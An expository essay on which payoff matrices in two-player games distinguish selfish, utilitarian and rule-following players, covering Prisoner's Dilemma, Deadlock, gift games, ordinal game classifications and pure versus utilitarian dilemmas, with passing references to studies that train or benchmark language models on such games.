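# Payoff structures that separate utilitarian, rule-following and selfish choices in games

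## The three objectives and why the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma does not separate them

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the familiar story, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and rewards each for confessing. Researchers in many disciplines have since used the game to study why people cooperate when doing so lowers their own payoff.

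A player who cooperates gives up some payoff, but her choice does not show why. She may have added up both players' payoffs and picked the larger total, as a utilitarian would, or she may have followed a norm of cooperating without looking at the totals. These motives can lead to very different conduct elsewhere, so telling them apart is useful, and doing so requires a game in which they lead to different actions. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma cannot separate them because its payoffs lead both the utilitarian and the norm-follower to cooperate.

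### The game

A payoff matrix lists what each player receives for every combination of actions. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses the matrix below to train language models. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to A, the player whose choice is under study, and the second is the other player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
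| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's own payoffs are R = 3 when both cooperate, S = 0 when only she cooperates, T = 4 when only she defects, and P = 1 when both defect. Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. This one is also symmetric, meaning the other player faces the same four payoffs from his side.

A's best response to an action by the other player is the action that gives her the most if he takes it. If he cooperates, she gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is her best response in both cases, so it is her dominant action, and she can choose it without predicting what he will do. The same holds for him. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which neither player can gain by changing only their own action. The only one here is mutual defection, which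 gives each player 1. Mutual cooperation would give each player 3, but either could get 4 by switching to defection while the other cooperates.

### The selfish player and the utilitarian

The selfish player maximises her own payoff, so she follows the reasoning just given and defects. She only has to rank her own four payoffs, and nobody has to compare her points with the other player's.

The joint-welfare maximiser, or utilitarian, picks the action that gives the largest sum of payoffs, given what the other player does or what she expects him to do. Bergstrom (2009), in *Ethics, Evolution, and Games among neighbors*, writes this objective as a formula and calls it the "Love-thy-neighbor" rule, after Leviticus. Let u(x, y) be the payoff to someone who takes action x while her neighbour takes action y. In a symmetric game the neighbour then receives u(y, x), and the rule is to choose x so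 as to maximise

L(x, y) = u(x, y) + u(y, x).

If the other player cooperates, A's cooperation brings the pair's total to 3 + 3 = 6, and her defection brings it to 4 + 0 = 4. If he defects, her cooperation gives a total of 0 + 4 = 4, and her defection gives 1 + 1 = 2. Cooperation is therefore dominant for her, as defection is for the selfish player. Unlike the selfish player, she has to assume that payoffs can be added across people. This is a strong assumption about welfare, but a harmless one when the payoffs are points in a game.

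The formula holds y fixed while x varies, so the utilitarian here is an act utilitarian, who takes the other player's choice as given and asks what her own act adds to the total. A rule utilitarian would ask which action would produce the largest total if everyone adopted it. In a symmetric game that means maximising u(x, x) + u(x, x), which is twice the payoff that the universalisation rule (described below) maximises. A rule utilitarian and a follower of the universalisation rule would therefore agree in every symmetric game, whatever the payoffs. Some of the disagreement between utilitarians and Kantians in games thus depends on which kind of utilitarian is meant.

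### Four rules that a rule follower might hold

A rule follower chooses by applying a norm about actions. Different norms can recommend different actions, so we need to know which one she follows to predict her choice.

The unconditional rule is to cooperate whatever the other player does. One earlier version is the golden rule in its positive form, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you", which Bergstrom finds in Luke's gospel and, in similar words, in Aristotle and a Jain scripture. Under this rule, A maximises the other player's payoff, u(y, x), and gives no weight to her own. In the matrix above, she would want him to cooperate whatever she did herself, because she would get 3 rather than 0 if she cooperated and 4 rather than 1 if she defected. The golden rule therefore requires her to cooperate. The same is true in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because R > S and T > P. Tennant,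 Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state the unconditional rule more directly, as a fixed reward for cooperating with any opponent, and treat it as a virtue of kindness.

Outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, following the golden rule can leave both players worse off. In Bergstrom's example, two friends each consider spending $80 on a bottle of scotch that the other values at $60. Each would like to receive a bottle, so if both follow the golden rule, both buy one, and each ends up $20 worse off than if neither had. A utilitarian would keep her money, because each gift costs $20 more than it is worth to the recipient.

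The rule against defecting on a cooperator is narrower, since it leaves open how to treat defectors. In repeated play, a cooperator is a player who cooperated in the last round. Tennant and colleagues (2025) implement the rule as a penalty for defecting on such a player, with a reward of zero for everything else. They present it as an example of deontological ethics, citing Kant, and also as a component of reciprocity. Reciprocity seems the better fit, since the duty depends on how the other player has behaved.

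Like the previous rule, the reciprocity rule requires cooperation with a cooperator, but it also requires defection against a defector. Someone who cooperates with a defector therefore breaks the reciprocity rule but not the previous one. The best-known form of the reciprocity rule in repeated games is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

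The universalisation rule is to choose the action that would serve you best if everyone chose it. It comes from Kant's categorical imperative, to act only on a maxim that you could will to become a universal law. Bergstrom writes it as maximising K(x, y) = u(x, x), and Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, call a player who maximises the same quantity *homo kantiensis*. In the matrix, she compares R = 3 with P = 1 and cooperates. Because u(x, x) does not depend on the other player's actual choice y, she cooperates with a defector too. Letting her randomise changes nothing at these payoffs, though it does in some other games.

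This rule considers only the player's own payoff, u(x, x), although it is easily mistaken for concern for others. The universaliser differs from the selfish player in the comparison she makes. *Universalizing and the we* (Studtmann and Gouri Suresh, 2021) distinguishes a Nash counterfactual (what would happen if I changed my behaviour and nobody else did?) from a Kantian one (what would happen if everyone changed?). The selfish player asks the Nash question about her own payoff, the utilitarian asks it about the sum of payoffs, and the universaliser asks the Kantian question about her own payoff.

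The universalisation rule is arguably not Kantian, because it applies to actions, whereas Kant's test applies to maxims. The economist John Roemer, whose theory of cooperation rests on a rule of this kind, accepts the point in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*. The difference matters in practice because a person might will the maxim "cooperate with those who cooperate" as universal law, and would then defect on defectors. Alger and Weibull avoid the problem by considering only maxims that do not depend on circumstances. The universalisation rule as defined here has the same restriction.

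Other norms permit defection. The negative golden rule, which Bergstrom quotes from Confucius and the Talmud, forbids imposing on others what one would not choose for oneself. In his model, a player maximises her own payoff without leaving her neighbour worse off than under some neutral action that neither harms nor helps. The payoffs don't determine which action is neutral. If defecting is neutral because it is simply not helping, a follower of the rule may defect, and will because it gives her a higher payoff. If cooperating is neutral, defecting harms her neighbour, so she must cooperate.

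### What a cooperative choice reveals

A player's response pattern is the pair of choices she makes against a cooperator and against a defector, in that order. The patterns in this matrix are as follows.

| Objective | Facing a cooperator | Facing a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defect | Defect |
| Joint welfare | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Unconditional rule | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Universalisation rule | Cooperate | Cooperate |
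| Rule against defecting on a cooperator | Cooperate | Either |
| Reciprocity rule | Cooperate | Defect |

If A plays once and cooperates, she is not selfish, provided that she understood the game and the payoffs include everything she stood to gain or lose. Her choice doesn't show which of the other objectives she has, because a utilitarian and followers of the unconditional and universalisation rules would also cooperate, as would a follower of the reciprocity rule who expected the other player to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues found the same tie in 2023, when agents trained on joint welfare and agents trained on norms all learned never to defect in a repeated version of the game.

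Observing A's responses as second mover helps a little. If the other player defects, a follower of the reciprocity rule will defect too, which distinguishes her from a utilitarian but not from a selfish player. Seeing her cooperate with a cooperator distinguishes her from a selfish player as well. Followers of the unconditional and universalisation rules respond to both moves exactly as a utilitarian does, so repeating the experiment with the same payoffs would never tell them apart from a utilitarian.

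Repeating the game between the same two players undermines the one inference that a single round supports, because players can now reward or punish each other's earlier moves. Suppose the other player uses the strategy known as GRIM, cooperating until A defects once and then defecting for ever, and that each round is followed by another with probability d. A can expect 3 + 3d + 3d² + … by always cooperating and 4 + d + d² + … by defecting from the start. The first sum is at least as large as the second whenever d is one third or more. A purely selfish player will then cooperate to keep the other player cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash noted in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment that GRIM is an equilibrium strategy when the game has no fixed end. For repeated games in general, Bergstrom cites the folk theorem, by which almost any feasible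 outcome can be an equilibrium if players can observe and punish one another. Steady cooperation between long-term partners is therefore weak evidence of any moral objective.

Measuring how strongly a player holds her objective does not break the tie in the one-shot game. Real people are presumably neither wholly selfish nor wholly moral, but with these payoffs a partly selfish utilitarian and a partly selfish universaliser start cooperating at the same threshold. Suppose the utilitarian maximises her own payoff plus a fraction r of the other player's. Facing a cooperator, she compares 3 + 3r with 4, and facing a defector she compares 4r with 1 + r, so in both cases she cooperates once r exceeds one third. Suppose the universaliser is Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis*, who puts weight k on the universalised payoff and 1 − k on her actual one. Facing a cooperator, she compares 3 with 4(1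 − k) + k, and facing a defector she compares 3k with 1, so in both cases she cooperates once k exceeds one third.

The utilitarian and the universaliser make the same choice in this matrix because cooperating always lowers the player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other does. Bergstrom shows that when payoffs have this additive form, someone who partly values her neighbour's payoff and someone who partly universalises always make the same choice if they give their moral objectives the same weight. An experimenter could increase the loss from cooperating step by step and record where each player stopped, but this would reveal only how much weight she gives to her moral objective, not which objective it is. The definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma does not require payoffs of this form, however. The ordering T > R > P > S is enough to make the selfish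 player defect and the universaliser (choosing between the two pure actions) cooperate, but it does not determine how S + T compares with 2R and with 2P, and the utilitarian's choice depends on those two comparisons.

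## How payoff sums sort the symmetric two-player games

Four comparisons determine what the selfish player and the utilitarian do in any symmetric two-player game. If the other player cooperates, A gets R by cooperating and T by defecting, so the selfish player cooperates when R > T. The utilitarian also counts the other player's payoff, which is R if A cooperates and S if she defects, since he is then the only cooperator, so she compares 2R with T + S. If the other player defects, A gets S by cooperating and P by defecting, so the selfish player compares S with P and the utilitarian compares T + S with 2P.

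| Objective | Cooperates with a cooperator if | Cooperates with a defector if |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | R > T | S > P |
| Joint welfare | 2R > T + S | T + S > 2P |
| Unconditional rule | Always | Always |

A follower of the unconditional rule ignores all four numbers. When the two sides of a comparison are equal, the objective permits either action.

Facing a cooperator, the utilitarian's condition for cooperating, 2R > T + S, can be rearranged as R − S > T − R. The left side is the other player's gain from A's cooperation, and the right side is A's loss. Facing a defector, the condition becomes T − P > P − S, which again compares the other player's gain with A's loss. Either quantity can be negative. The selfish player and the utilitarian disagree only when A's choice moves the two payoffs in opposite directions and changes the other player's payoff more than A's.

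### One choice between two actions cannot separate three objectives

Each of the three objectives recommends one of two actions, so at least two objectives must recommend the same action, whatever the payoffs. Since the unconditional rule always recommends cooperation, there are four possible combinations of recommendations when the other player cooperates. All three objectives may agree, or the selfish, utilitarian or rule-following objective may differ from the other two.

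An experimenter who wants to identify all three therefore needs a second game, a second contingency, a second role or a third action. Adding a second contingency is the easiest option, because the experimenter only has to ask A what she would do facing a cooperator and facing a defector. For example, the payoffs R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 3 still make a Prisoner's Dilemma. The selfish player defects in both cases. The utilitarian cooperates with a cooperator, for a total of 8 against 5, but defects on a defector, for a total of 6 against 5. The rule follower cooperates in both cases, so all three response patterns differ. However, the utilitarian now behaves exactly like someone who follows the reciprocity rule.

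A second role adds nothing in a symmetric game, where both players face the same choice, but it can help in an asymmetric one.

With a third action, a single choice can separate all three objectives. Suppose A can take 5 for herself and leave the other player 0, take 3 each, or take 2 and give him 6, and suppose she has promised to take 3 each. The selfish player takes the 5, the utilitarian gives the 6 (a total of 8), and the promise-keeper divides equally. A third action does not guarantee this separation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" Prisoner's Dilemma in which either player can opt out, giving both a payoff O between P and R. Facing a cooperator, the selfish player prefers T to O, and the utilitarian prefers a total of 2R to 2O, so neither opts out. Facing a defector, opting out is better than defecting both for A and for the pair, so neither defects.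 In either case, the three objectives lead to at most two of the three actions. Williams counted nearly two billion games in which each player has three actions and strictly ranks all the outcomes, so there is no short list to search for better examples.

### Three games that each isolate one objective

Each of the three games below has two actions. When the other player cooperates, one objective leads to a different action from the other two, and which objective that is changes from game to game. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, so reading down a column gives her payoffs in the order R, S, T, P.

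| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Deadlock | Gift game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Only A cooperates | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 7, 3 |
| Only A defects | 4, 0 | 5, 0 | 3, 7 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, cooperating lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so only the selfish player defects.

In Deadlock, only the rule follower cooperates. When the other player cooperates, cooperating lowers A's payoff by 3 and raises the other player's by only 2. The selfish player defects to get 5 instead of 2, and the utilitarian defects because the total is then 5 instead of 4. Deadlock is the usual name for any game with T > P > R > S, in which both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Bergstrom's example of two friends with their bottles of scotch is a Deadlock.

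Heckathorn (1996) calls the same game the "altruist's dilemma" in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*. He derives it from a Prisoner's Dilemma over a shared good by lowering the good's value until it is worth less than what its contributors give up for it. In his example, the senior members of his extended family decided that the adults were spending too much on presents for one another and had each adult draw one name from a hat instead. Egoists have no dilemma in this game, because defecting is best for each of them and for the group. Altruists do badly because each cooperates for the other's sake. Heckathorn's altruist follows the golden rule, whereas a utilitarian would defect, given the payoffs in the table.

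Cooperation in Deadlock is good evidence against the selfish and utilitarian objectives, but the game does not fully separate rule-followers from other players. Someone who cares about the other player's payoff more than one and a half times as much as her own would also cooperate with a cooperator here. Some rules also recommend defection. A follower of the universalisation rule compares R = 2 with P = 4 and defects, as the selfish player and the utilitarian do. To distinguish her from both, an experimenter needs a game in which mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one-sided defection raises the total payoff.

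In the gift game, only the utilitarian defects against a cooperator. If A defects on a cooperator, she gives up 1 and the other player gains 3, so defecting amounts to a gift. The selfish player cooperates to keep her 4, while the utilitarian defects because this raises the total from 8 to 10. If both players defect, each ends up with 1, so the utilitarian cooperates if she knows that the other player is defecting. Her choice depends on what she expects him to do, as it also does in some better-known games.

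The word "cooperate" is misleading in the gift game. A golden-rule follower would give the gift instead of cooperating, since the other player prefers 7 to 4. A rule follower who cooperates must have a reason other than the action's effect on payoffs, such as a promise, an instruction or a convention. The gift game can therefore test a norm such as promise-keeping, but not a norm of helping others.

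### Any two of the three games identify all three objectives

Facing a cooperator, the three objectives recommend the following.

| Objective | Prisoner's Dilemma | Deadlock | Gift game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Joint welfare | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Unconditional rule | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Any two columns are enough to tell all three rows apart. This doesn't depend on these particular payoffs, only on the two games isolating different objectives. If one objective leads to a different choice from the other two, the game distinguishes it from both but doesn't distinguish those two from each other. A second game that isolates either of the remaining objectives does. Two games that isolate the same objective, such as two ordinary Prisoner's Dilemmas with larger and smaller stakes, still leave the other two indistinguishable.

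Two games with two actions each allow four pairs of answers, and each of the three objectives predicts a different one. The fourth pair, defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperating in Deadlock, fits none of the objectives, so it is a useful check for people who may have misunderstood the games or chosen carelessly. The check is weak with only two games, because a person who answers at random has a three in four chance of matching an objective. With all three games there are eight possible sets of answers, and that chance falls to three in eight.

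The result also covers only the listed objectives. In each column, players who follow the unconditional rule, the rule against defecting on a cooperator, or the reciprocity rule all give the same answer. Telling these rules apart requires A to respond to a defector.

The Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock are probably the best pair in practice. With the payoffs above, the choices of the selfish player, the utilitarian and the follower of the unconditional rule in each game don't depend on what the other player does, so the experimenter can let both players move at once without finding out what A expects. With the gift game, the experimenter has to tell A that the other player has cooperated, or ask her what she would do in that case.

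He can also hold A's own incentives fixed across the pair. Doubling the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives 6, 0, 8, 2. Subtracting 5 from what each player receives when the other cooperates then lowers R and T but leaves S and P alone, which gives 1, 0, 3, 2, a Deadlock. In both games A loses exactly 2 by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so a selfish player has no reason to treat them differently. But the other player's gain from her cooperation falls from 6 to 1. If A cooperates in the first game and defects in the second, a change in what she loses by cooperating cannot explain it. García-Galocha, Iñarra and Iriberri, in *Do Nonstrategic Considerations Matter for Behavior in Games?*, study experimentally how people respond to changes of this kind. They use a method that splits any finite game into a strategic component, which fixes the players' incentives, and a nonstrategic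 component, where these changes occur.

### What the ordinal classifications leave out

Game theorists already have complete lists of the two-player, two-action games, which are a natural place to look for games that separate objectives. In 1966 Anatol Rapoport and Melvyn Guyer listed the 78 strict ordinal games, in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties and only the ranking matters. *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) explains the count. Each player can rank four outcomes in 4! = 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible matrices. Swapping the two rows or the two columns only renames a player's actions, so each game appears in four versions, which leaves 144 games. If games that differ only by swapping the two players also count as the same, 78 remain.

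The last step reduces the number from 144 to 78, slightly more than half, because 12 of the games are symmetric and stay as they are, while the other 132 form 66 pairs (66 + 12 = 78), according to *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023). Robinson and Goforth (2005) kept both members of each pair and arranged all 144 games in a twelve-by-twelve "periodic table". The two totals therefore describe the same set of games. Researchers sometimes confuse them. For example, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit Rapoport and Guyer with the figure of 144 in *GT-HARMBENCH*. Allowing ties raises the number from 78 to 726, according to *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025).

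Rapoport and Guyer sorted their 78 games into ten categories by which outcome self-interested players would reach and whether either would have reason to leave it. They looked first for dominant actions. If neither player had one, they looked for a single outcome that no other outcome improves on for both players, and failing that they assumed each player would choose the action with the better worst case. The Prisoner's Dilemma has its own category because it is the only strict game in which this reasoning leads to a stable outcome when another would be better for both players. Deadlock and the gift game are both "strongly stable", because dominant actions lead both players to their second-best payoff and neither can improve on it by moving or threatening to move. The category combines a game that isolates the rule follower with one that isolates the utilitarian, which is reasonable for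 a taxonomy meant to predict selfish play.

The gift game also appears in the periodic table, where neighbouring games differ by a swap of two adjacent payoff ranks. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, calls the gift game Compromise and places it next to Deadlock, which is next to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Swapping the middle two payoffs turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Deadlock, and then swapping the lowest two turns Deadlock into Compromise, with the names of the actions reversed.

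Reversing the names of the actions does not change a game's place in Bruns's classification, but it changes what a rule follower does. If giving is called cooperating in the gift game, the payoffs become R = 1, S = 3, T = 7 and P = 4, and a player who keeps what she has is now a defector. A's options against such a player have the same consequences as before. The selfish player still keeps and the utilitarian still gives, but the follower of the unconditional rule now gives as well, because she follows the name. The selfish player is now the only one who chooses differently from the other two, whereas before it was the utilitarian. The two versions are the same game in Robinson and Goforth's table, so a reader cannot tell from the table which objective a game isolates without also knowing which action the norm requires.

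It also leaves out the size of the payoffs. The ranking always determines the selfish player's choice, because she compares single payoffs. The utilitarian compares 2R and 2P with T + S, and the ranking determines the result of such a comparison only when R (or P) is above both T and S or below both. It determines both comparisons in six of the twelve symmetric games. In the other six, which are the Prisoner's Dilemma, Deadlock, Compromise, Chicken, Stag Hunt and a game that Bruns calls Peace, R or P lies between T and S, so the ranking doesn't determine at least one comparison. Most of the games that interest researchers in cooperation are in this second group. *TMGBench* (2024), a benchmark of language models' strategic reasoning, draws on all 144 classes. That range is valuable for its purpose, but a test of utilitarian choice would also have to specify the actual payoffs.

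### Why a game's name does not fix the utilitarian's choice

In Deadlock, the utilitarian's choice can depend on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If R rises from 2 to 3 in the matrix above and the other payoffs stay the same, the order is still T > P > R > S, so the game is still Deadlock and the selfish player still defects. But mutual cooperation now gives the pair a total of 6 rather than 4, which is more than the 5 from one-sided defection. The utilitarian therefore cooperates with a cooperator, as the rule follower does, and only the selfish player defects. Before the change, only the rule follower cooperated.

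Cobben and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a large set of games. Their benchmark presents language models with 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on six symmetric games. Another language model, GPT-5.1, generated the payoffs to fit each game's ranking. In 61% of the 379 Chicken scenarios, mutual cooperation has a larger total payoff than any other outcome. In another 33% it ties with the outcome in which one side gives way, and in about 6% the latter has the larger total. When the researchers redrew the payoffs at random without changing their order, the outcome with the largest total changed in 67% of the draws for Chicken.

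The best outcome never changed for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the only redraws kept were those in which 2R remained larger than T + S, which guarantees that result. The comparison also looks for the best of the four outcomes, whereas a utilitarian looks for the best reply to a given action. In Stag Hunt, for example, the payoff ranking fixes the best outcome but not the utilitarian's reply to a defector.

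The sizes of the payoffs are still not enough, because the utilitarian must add one person's payoffs to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma never compares the two players' payoffs, even when the game is asymmetric. It follows that multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number leaves the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Take the matrix 3, 0, 4, 1 and divide everything the other player receives by ten. Both selfish players still defect. If the other player cooperates, however, A's cooperation now produces a total of 3 + 0.3 = 3.3, and her defection produces 4 + 0 = 4, so the utilitarian defects. She defects on a defector too, for a total of 1.1 against 0.4. (Adding a constant to all of his payoffs would change nothing, since it would raise both totals equally. Only the unit matters.)

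Some critics conclude that such sums have no meaning. On a standard view, a player's payoffs only represent his preferences, and multiplying them all by ten represents the same preferences just as well. If nothing about him makes one unit correct, no fact determines whether his gain of 3 is larger than the other player's loss of 1, and the action with the largest total is undefined until someone chooses the units. Cobben and colleagues accept that their measure presupposes payoffs that are comparable between people. They defend equal weights because a symmetric game puts both players on a common scale. This convention seems sensible, but it does not answer the critics, who can divide one player's payoffs by ten and remove the symmetry without changing anyone's preferences.

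When the payoffs are money or points, a better reply is that the experimenter can define a joint-welfare maximiser as someone who maximises the total number of dollars, since dollars can be added whoever receives them. There is then a fact about whether A has that objective, even if welfare itself cannot be compared between people. This reply works less well for scenarios that describe their outcomes only in words, like the lost elections and arms races in Cobben and colleagues' benchmark, because the player may never see the numbers that define the total.

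A utilitarian participant may also be maximising a different total from the stipulated one. Suppose A believes the other player is much richer than she is, and that a dollar does him less than a third as much good as it does her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, she will defect to maximise total welfare as she sees it, and the experimenter will record her as selfish. The partly selfish utilitarian has the same threshold of one third, because caring less about the other player's payoffs has the same effect on the sum as shrinking them. The experimenter therefore cannot tell from A's choices in the game whether she cares little about the other player or thinks he has little use for the money.

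## Prisoner's Dilemmas in which one-sided defection raises the total

A symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma has three possible totals. The pair gets 2P if nobody cooperates, T + S if one player does, and 2R if both do. Since R > P, 2R is larger than 2P, but the definition doesn't fix where T + S falls. It can lie between the other two totals, above both or below both, and the utilitarian behaves differently in each case.

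| Region | Example (R, S, T, P) | Total with 0, 1, 2 cooperators | Utilitarian facing a cooperator | Utilitarian facing a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle: 2P < T + S < 2R | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 2, 4, 6 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Upper: T + S > 2R | 3, 0, 8, 1 | 2, 8, 6 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Lower: T + S < 2P | 5, −1, 6, 3 | 6, 5, 10 | Cooperate | Defect |

The utilitarian compares T + S with 2R when the other player cooperates and with 2P when he defects. She never defects in both cases, because T + S would have to be above 2R and below 2P, and 2R is greater than 2P. The selfish player defects in both cases, so in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma her choices always differ from his in at least one case, as long as she counts both players' payoffs equally.

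An exchange of goods falls in the middle region. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each can keep their cap or give it away. If each values their own cap at V and the other's at kV, with k > 1, then R = kV, S = 0, T = V + kV and P = V. So T + S = P + R, which is exactly halfway between 2P and 2R. The same is true whenever the cost and benefit of cooperating don't depend on what the other player does, so a game can fall outside the middle region only if the cost or the benefit varies with the other player's choice.

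In the lower example, cooperating with a cooperator lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 6, but cooperating with a defector lowers hers by 4 and raises his by only 3. A joint project can have payoffs like these if one person's work is of little use without the other's. A utilitarian cooperates with a cooperator but defects against a defector, because cooperating would then lower the total. Someone following the reciprocity rule makes the same choices, though the utilitarian isn't trying to reciprocate. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs payoffs from another region.

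The upper region contains tasks that one person does better alone. The online essay *Classifying games like the Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests the name "Too Many Cooks" for what appears to be this case. Two cooks spoil the broth, but spoiled broth is better than none, and each person would rather go hungry than cook alone. The total is highest when one person cooks, although that person would be better off not cooking.

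### One matrix that separates four objectives

The upper example has the following matrix.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 8 |
| **A defects** | 8, 0 | 1, 1 |

The selfish player defects on a cooperator to get 8 rather than 3, and on a defector to get 1 rather than 0. The utilitarian also defects on a cooperator, because the total is then 8 rather than 6. But she cooperates with a defector, because giving up her 1 point raises his payoff from 1 to 8 and the total from 2 to 8. The unconditional and reciprocity rules don't depend on the payoffs, so players who follow them make the same choices as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

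| Objective | Facing a cooperator | Facing a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defect | Defect |
| Joint welfare | Defect | Cooperate |
| Unconditional rule | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Reciprocity rule | Cooperate | Defect |

The experimenter needs to know how A responds both to cooperation and to defection. A player who defects on a cooperator could be selfish or utilitarian, and one who cooperates with a defector could be a utilitarian or a follower of the unconditional rule. The experimenter can ask A for both responses before she learns what the other player has done, as some experiments with sequential dilemmas do. If both players move at once, he sees only one choice, and a utilitarian's choice depends on what she expects the other player to do. If she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability q, the expected total is 8 − 2q if she cooperates and 2 + 6q if she defects,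 so she cooperates only if q is below three quarters.

Some rules can still lead to the same choices. The universalisation rule, applied to the two pure actions, prescribes the same choices as the unconditional rule. Someone who follows the rule against defecting on a cooperator can make the same choices as a follower of either the unconditional rule or the reciprocity rule.

Using the matrix only once also gives the experimenter no way to detect careless answers, because each of the four possible pairs of answers fits one of the objectives. The experimenter can check for them by repeating the questions with T = 4 instead of 8, which gives the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Of the four players in the table, only the utilitarian should then change an answer.

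The separation is less clear for people who hold an objective only partly. Let r again be the weight A gives the other player's payoff relative to her own. She compares 3 + 3r with 8 when facing a cooperator, and 8r with 1 + r when facing a defector. She gives the same two answers as a utilitarian whenever r is between 1/7 and 5/3. A mostly selfish person who would give up 1 point to bring someone else 7 is in that range, so A's answers alone don't show that she weighs both players' payoffs equally.

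A partial universaliser can make the same choices as a utilitarian, although she gives no weight to the other player's payoff. If k is again the weight she puts on the universalised payoff, she cooperates with a defector once k exceeds 1/3 but with a cooperator only once k exceeds 5/7, so her choices match a utilitarian's between those values. Changing the payoffs within the upper region can shrink this range but never remove it, because removing it would require T − R to be no larger than P − S. In the upper region, T − R is larger than R − S, which is larger than P − S.

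A second game mostly solves this problem. With R = 4, S = 1, T = 6 and P = 3, cooperating always lowers A's payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3. A full utilitarian cooperates whatever the other player does, but a partial utilitarian does so only if r is above 2/3, and a partial universaliser only if k is above 2/3. Someone who cooperates here and gives the utilitarian's answers in the upper example must therefore have r between 2/3 and 5/3 or, if she is a universaliser, k between 2/3 and 5/7, a range that includes very few universalisers.

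### Pure and utilitarian dilemmas

In *Pure and Utilitarian Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Kuhn and Moresi (1995) remarked that a good definition of the game was surprisingly hard to find, and that the conditions different authors gave didn't always agree. They proposed distinguishing pure from impure dilemmas, and utilitarian from nonutilitarian ones. They apply "utilitarian" to games, while elsewhere in this discussion it describes a player.

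A dilemma is pure if the players cannot both improve on mutual cooperation by randomising independently. The 3, 0, 8, 1 matrix is impure. Suppose players A and B each defect independently with probability 1%. Compared with mutual cooperation, A gains 5 when only A defects and loses 3 when only B defects. These events are equally likely, so A gains about 0.02 per game on average, as does B. If both players use the same probability of cooperating, they do best when it is three quarters, which gives each an expected payoff of 3.25 instead of 3.

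Randomising therefore changes what the universalisation rule recommends. A would do best if everyone cooperated with probability three quarters, and a rule utilitarian would recommend the same probability. Everyone does worse if all players always cooperate than if they follow this rule, so morality might, oddly, require people to randomise. An experimenter who sees such a player defect once could easily mistake her for a selfish one.

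The other distinction is whether both players could do better than mutual cooperation by choosing another outcome and then transferring payoff from one to the other. If they could, the dilemma is nonutilitarian. In the example, A could defect on a cooperator, collect 8 and hand over 4, leaving each with 4 rather than 3. Such an improvement is possible whenever another outcome has a larger total payoff than mutual cooperation. So in a nonutilitarian dilemma, a utilitarian in at least one of the two roles has reason to defect on a cooperator.

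In symmetric games, the pure/impure and utilitarian/nonutilitarian distinctions coincide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a symmetric dilemma is pure exactly when R is at least half of T + S, which is also the condition for mutual cooperation to have the largest total. Dilemmas in the upper region are therefore impure and nonutilitarian, while those in the middle and lower regions are pure and utilitarian. Neither distinction marks the boundary at 2P, where the utilitarian's response to a defector changes.

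The two come apart in asymmetric games. For players 1 and 2, the dilemma is pure if

(T₁ − R₁)(T₂ − R₂) ≤ (R₁ − S₁)(R₂ − S₂).

Dividing all of one player's payoffs by ten divides both sides of this condition by ten, so a pure dilemma stays pure. Purity can therefore be defined without comparing one person's payoffs with another's, which makes it the safer concept for anyone who doubts such comparisons. But the division can change which outcome has the largest total. In the earlier example, which divided the other player's payoffs in the 3, 0, 4, 1 matrix by ten, the dilemma is still pure, but the total is larger when only A defects than when both players cooperate. This makes purity less useful for predicting what a utilitarian will do.

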